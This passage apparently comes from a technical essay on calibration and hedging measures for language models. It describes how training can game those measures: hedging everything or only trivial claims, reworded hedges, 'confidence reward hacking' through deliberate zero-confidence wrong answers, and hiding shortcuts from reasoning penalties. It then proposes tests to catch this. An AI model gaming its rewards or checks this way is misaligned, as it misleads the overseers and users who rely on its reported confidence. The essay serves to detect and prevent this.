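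4. **Sample each answer repeatedly.** This shows whether the model's own confidence has changed. Kalai and colleagues note that models are often well calibrated before post-training and may be less so afterwards. If the samples agree more but accuracy hasn't improved, training has probably raised the model's confidence without adding knowledge.
5. **Compare the hedges on right and wrong answers.** If the reward model is available, score each answer with and without its hedge to see whether there was a reason to drop it.

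Suppose 400 questions pass the third step, with 300 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and sampled confidence hasn't changed. Hedging falls from 120 answers to 40. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Hedged, of 100 wrong | Hedged, of 300 right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50 | 70 | 0.63 |
| After, if hedges disappeared everywhere | 15 | 25 | 0.53 |
| After, if mostly needless hedges disappeared | 35 | 5 | 0.67 |

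In both cases the model hedges a third as often as before and is no more accurate. In the first case, training has removed most of the warning that the hedges gave. In the second, the remaining hedges indicate errors more reliably than the original ones did, although 15 wrong answers that used to be hedged no longer are.

The questions that pass the third step are probably easier than average, because a model's answers change most when its confidence is low. The report should therefore also include results for all the questions, with the changed answers grouped separately.

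Developers of closed models rarely release the earlier version, so outsiders can't run this check on those models. They can still vary the marking scheme in the prompt, as in the SimpleQA experiment, and measure hedges as well as abstentions. If a model hedges 5% of its answers by default and 25% when told that expressing doubt earns credit, the default rate is a poor measure of how often it is unsure.

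## Gaming a hedging or confidence measure, and how to test for it

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. For hedging, the regularity is that models hedge more often when they are wrong, because a lack of knowledge can cause both the hedge and the error. If developers reward a hedging score, the reward becomes a second cause of hedging, unrelated to what the model knows.

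Suppose a model gets 100 of 400 answers wrong. It hedges 40 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones, so a hedged answer is wrong 57% of the time. Its developers then add a reward for every wrong answer that contains a hedge. The model can't tell exactly which answers are wrong, so it earns more reward by hedging most answers, including 90 of the wrong ones and 240 of the right ones. The share of wrong answers with a hedge rises from 40% to 90%, but hedging becomes a worse sign of error. A hedged answer is now wrong only 27% of the time, hardly more than the 25% for all answers, and the AUROC has fallen from 0.65 to 0.55.

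The same thing can happen without any training. A team that tries 50 system prompts and keeps the one with the highest score is also optimising for the measure, and may well pick a prompt that scores highly because of a flaw in the measure.

### Raising the score by changing the words

A model can improve most hedging scores without any gain in knowledge, most simply by hedging every answer. This raises any count of hedges and lowers the share of wrong answers that have no hedge, which was 75.3% in the five-model test described earlier. If a model began every answer with "I think", that figure would fall to zero. Hedging everything can also produce a good ECE if the probability readers usually assign to the hedge happens to match the model's overall accuracy. But AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level.

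A model can also game measures of faithful calibration by repeating one stock phrase, because these measures don't penalise using the same wording every time. If the phrase has a decisiveness of 0.5, the model can get the cMFG of 0.75 calculated earlier. Switching at random between "I think", "I believe" and "as far as I know" would make the text look more varied without adding information. Both tactics can be detected from the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which can't be calculated if decisiveness never changes and is about zero if it changes at random.

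A third trick is to hedge only trivial claims, as in "Paris is probably the capital of France. The safe dose is 50 mg." Suppose two models each write 100 answers, each with five claims. In each answer, four claims are common knowledge and always right, and the fifth has a 50% chance of being right. Both models use one hedge per answer.

| | Hedges the doubtful claim | Hedges a trivial claim |
|---|---|---|
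| Answers with a hedge | 100% | 100% |
| Claims with a hedge | 20% | 20% |
| AUROC over all claims | 0.94 | 0.39 |

Counting hedges cannot distinguish these models, whether the count is per word, per claim or per answer. Only matching each hedge to its claim shows that the second model's hedges are misleading.

Trivial claims can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a model firmly states 100 doubtful claims and half are wrong. If a firm statement counts as a confidence of 1.0, the ECE is 0.5. If the model also firmly states 400 unnecessary but true claims, the ECE falls to 0.1. To prevent this, an evaluator can decide in advance which claims answer the question and score only those.

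Finally, a model can change its wording without changing how much doubt it expresses. If developers reward text with few hedges, the model can replace "might" with an unusual phrase that expresses the same doubt. Word lists would probably miss many such phrases, since Kwon's expanded list found only 14% of the new phrasings he tried. If developers reward hedges instead, the model can add listed words that express no doubt, as in "You may be glad to hear that the drug works." Both tactics make word lists miscount hedges, and they can also mislead classifiers that have learned to associate particular words with doubt. An AI judge that reads the whole sentence should be harder to mislead, but it has other biases that training could exploit.

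Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can also hide a problem without solving it, because the model may learn to stop mentioning a shortcut while still taking it.

### How a proper scoring rule can reward a wrong answer

A language model rewarded for the accuracy of its stated confidence can game the measure by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Rewarding a confidence number still seems safer than rewarding hedges, because developers can check the number against an answer key. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, a model that has a 30% chance of being right does best by saying 30%. But Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts, and forecasters can't change the weather to improve their scores. A language model can change the answer it is scored on, so it can choose one whose outcome is certain.

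Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They study reinforcement learning, which gives a model a reward for each output and makes the kinds of output with higher rewards more likely. If a model happens to write "Unknown" with zero confidence and gets a higher reward than for its real attempts, training will make that output more common, even if the model has no intent to cheat.

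Let c be the confidence the model states and p its true chance of being right if it tries. If the Brier score is the only reward, a right answer earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². An honest model states c = p and earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 when p is 0.3. But a model that gives an answer certain to be wrong, and states zero confidence in it, earns 0, the highest reward possible, so it has no reason to get anything right.

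The obvious remedy is to add a point for each right answer, but this is not always enough. Suppose the developers also double the weight of the Brier score:

reward if right = 1 − 2(1 − c)²

reward if wrong = −2c²

The average reward is then

p × [1 − 2(1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × 2c² = 4pc − 2c² − p

For any given p, this is highest when c = p, so the rule still rewards honest confidence. Putting p in place of c gives the honest model's average reward:

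4p² − 2p² − p = p(2p − 1)

At p = 0.3, an honest attempt scores 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate error with zero confidence. The same is true whenever p is below 0.5.

If the weight is 1 instead of 2, the average reward is 2pc − c². It is again highest when c = p, but the honest reward is now p², or 0.09 at p = 0.3. This is always above zero, so trying is always better than not trying. The table compares the honest reward under the three schemes.

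| Chance of being right | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | Correctness and Brier, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Deliberate error, zero confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues prove that, under any proper scheme, the honest reward never falls as p rises if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. A weight of 2 fails this test because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. A weight of 1 passes because both earn 0 at zero confidence, and a right answer earns more at every higher level. Tan and colleagues also show that, apart from added constants, every scheme that passes is a weighted combination of the abstention rules that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

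The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is harder to protect from gaming. For a stated confidence c, it gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If a right answer also earns one point, a model can expect a higher score from a deliberate error whenever p, its chance of being right, is below about 0.65. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that no fixed bonus removes this problem, because the penalty for being right with almost no confidence has no limit. Developers can reduce the risk by giving the logarithm a small weight and setting a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum of about 0.5%, which left no value of p at which a deliberate error would score higher, and they saw no sign of gaming.

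### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the training questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. Their main method uses the sound reward, with a weight of 1. The two versions with no reward for correctness started from a model they had already trained for accuracy.

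| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Brier only, applied to the whole output | 0% | 0.00 | None |
| Brier only, applied to the text about confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The sound reward greatly improved calibration and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the lowest ECE came from a useless model, trained with the Brier score as the only reward for the whole output. It learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its calibration was perfect because those answers were always wrong.

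The logarithmic reward didn't cause a collapse on HotpotQA, although in theory it could have. It did cause one on a simpler task, where the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. The model could also answer −1, which was never right. With the logarithmic reward it answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was zero, while with the sound Brier reward it made real predictions and got 34.4% right.

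Tan and colleagues found a less obvious failure, in which a model gives up mainly on hard questions. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed at random, and counted abstentions as wrong.

| Accuracy by reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
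| Correctness and logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a weight of 2, the model's accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the calculation above, since a deliberate error raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is low. Accuracy fell further with the logarithmic reward, which has a higher break-even point.

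At the end of training, the model gave essentially the same company name in all eight attempts at one question, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another question, it gave replies such as "Unknown" with zero confidence six times and guessed "Hog" twice, with 60% and 70% confidence. On a third, it gave up all eight times. Tan and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they show how the model behaved but not how often.

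The developers wanted the model's best attempt, but by choosing a weight of 2 they had in effect told it to answer "Unknown" whenever its chance of being right was below 50%, probably without realising it. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer when the evidence is missing, and some users would prefer it to a guess with a 20% chance of being right.

The theory shows when gaming would increase a model's reward, but not whether the model will learn to do it. The same reward, with a weight of 2, had almost no effect on accuracy on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, even though the model got only about a third of the hard problems right. On DeepMath-103K, another mathematics set, it reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every difficulty level. A different model, Qwen3 4B, didn't game the reward on DeepMath-103K. A developer who tests a reward on one model and dataset therefore can't assume it is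 safe on others.

### When gaming looks like better calibration

The results for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, show how easily developers could miss the problem. The abstention rates come from an AI judge.

| Gemma 4 E2B on the modified HotpotQA | Accuracy | Abstentions | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1% | 22% | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only | 39.8% | 0% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
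| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 41.9% | 2% | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 29.8% | 43% | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The last model answers fewer questions correctly than the other two trained models, which get about 40% right. Someone who compared it only with the untrained model would miss this loss and see a clear success, because accuracy is almost unchanged, AUROC is up from 0.74 to 0.90, and the Brier score (where lower is better) has fallen by more than two thirds.

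Most of the rise in AUROC comes from the abstentions, because an "Unknown" with zero confidence is a wrong answer that is easy to rank below the right ones. If all the abstentions were wrong and had lower confidence than every right answer, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.75 for the remaining answers, or 0.61 using a second judge's higher count of abstentions. The same calculation for the sound reward gives 0.71 or 0.72. So there is little evidence that the model that gamed the reward was better at telling which of its real attempts were right.

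A reward can be safe from gaming and still affect how confident a model sounds. Tan and colleagues designed a series of such rewards, some of which penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence and some the reverse. A model scores best under all of them by stating its confidence honestly, but training doesn't always teach it to do so. On BigMath, a reward that penalises overconfidence relatively lightly left Qwen2.5 3B with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the Brier reward with a weight of 1. Two models with equal knowledge could therefore state different levels of confidence because their developers chose different rewards.

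### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Another way to prevent gaming is to stop the reward for confidence from acting on the answer. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give its confidence before its answer. They sample several outputs for each question and use the share of correct answers as the target confidence. If six of eight answers are correct, the target is 0.75, and a confidence of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.15², or 0.0225. This reward adjusts only the confidence text, while a separate reward for correctness adjusts only the answer.

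Li and colleagues warn that training for accuracy first and confidence afterwards can lead a model to refuse or answer evasively, because a model that always refuses has a success rate of zero, which is easy to predict. If both rewards are used from the start, a model that refuses loses the reward for correctness. After they trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics problems alone, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions.

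Separating the rewards removes the direct incentive to give bad answers, but training one part of the output can still change the other, because the same model produces both. Separating them also doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the text about confidence, accuracy held up and the ECE was low, but the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

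Rewards for faithful calibration could have a similar loophole, although none of these experiments tested such a reward. Suppose a model answers "1932" in 60% of samples and "1931" in the rest, always without a hedge. Its average faithfulness is about 0.52. Training could raise this to 1.0 by teaching the model to hedge or by teaching it to give the same answer every time. If that answer were "1931" and the truth were 1932, the model would score 1.0 while being wrong in every sample.

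### Testing a measure before and after optimisation

Four tests can catch most of these tricks, though each has gaps.

One way to test a measure before using it is to **score constant strategies**, meaning models that always do the same thing. The table uses 100 questions, of which the model can get 70 right. The last row shows a model that states 90% confidence in 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 50% confidence in the other 50, 25 of them right.

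| Strategy | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain (1.0) | 70% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Always "probably" (0.70) | 70% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Always "Unknown" (0) | 0% | 0.00 | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Confidence varies with doubt | 70% | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

ECE can't distinguish between the last three strategies, and the Brier score ranks the useless one first. Accuracy minus the Brier score, which equals the average reward with a weight of 1, ranks the most informative strategy first and the useless one last. In the Gemma experiment, this difference was 0.21 for the sound reward and 0.17 for the one with a weight of 2.

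If a model can look well calibrated on a dataset by always stating about the same confidence, the dataset is too easy to be a good test. Damani and colleagues found that their correctness-only model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. It nearly always stated between 85% and 100% confidence, and about 90% of its answers happened to be right.

This test misses strategies in which hedging varies between answers but doesn't depend on what the model knows, such as hedging on every medical question or in every long answer. Adding a few of these to the table helps. An evaluator can also take a fixed set of answers, add a hedge to the first sentence of each, and see whether the score improves. A model may still learn a strategy in training that nobody thought to test.

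**Evaluations should report accuracy and coverage alongside the measure.** Coverage would have revealed the Gemma model's abstentions immediately. Both figures should be split between easy and hard questions, because gains on one group can hide losses on the other. The best comparison is with a model trained the same way for correctness alone, not just with the model before training.

Accuracy and coverage don't reveal tricks that change only the wording, such as hedging trivial claims. A deliberate wrong answer that looks like a real attempt also leaves coverage unchanged. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove gaming either, since one of the sound rewards lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath-103K problems from 53% to 33%, perhaps because it slowed learning.

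**A second measure kept out of training can catch problems with the first.** If the reward uses a stated number, the second measure could be how certain the written explanation sounds. In several of Tan and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5 3B's stated confidence settled at about 10% while its accuracy kept rising. In one example, its explanation described the answer as "directly derived" from a source, but its stated confidence was 10. The researchers suspect that the model confused a 0 to 100 scale with a 0 to 10 scale. The problem mostly disappeared when they repeated the runs, but routinely comparing the words with the number would have caught it.

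Another test is to ask the model the same question many times, average its confidence in each distinct answer, and add up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. Damani and colleagues found that their method kept the total near 1 on HotpotQA, but the total rose above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, where the model was sometimes confident in contradictory answers.

A second measure can share the first one's flaws, as when two word lists omit the same hedging phrases. It also stops being independent if developers use it to choose between training runs, because they are then optimising for both measures. The safest approach is to keep one measure unused until the final check.

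**Rechecking validity after optimisation.** Training or a search for better prompts changes how the model writes, so earlier evidence of validity may no longer apply. The evaluator should collect new answers, label a fresh sample of hedges by hand, and recalculate precision, recall and AUROC. If the measure is meant to capture perceived certainty, people should also rate the new text. If the score has improved but its link with the target has weakened, the improvement probably came from gaming.

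The new test should include subjects that were not part of the training. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the sound method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 on six other datasets. Training on correctness alone did much worse, at 0.46, but someone who tested the sound method only on HotpotQA would have expected far better calibration elsewhere than it achieved. Even a broad test can miss rare failures, and a model that detects the test may behave differently in ordinary use.
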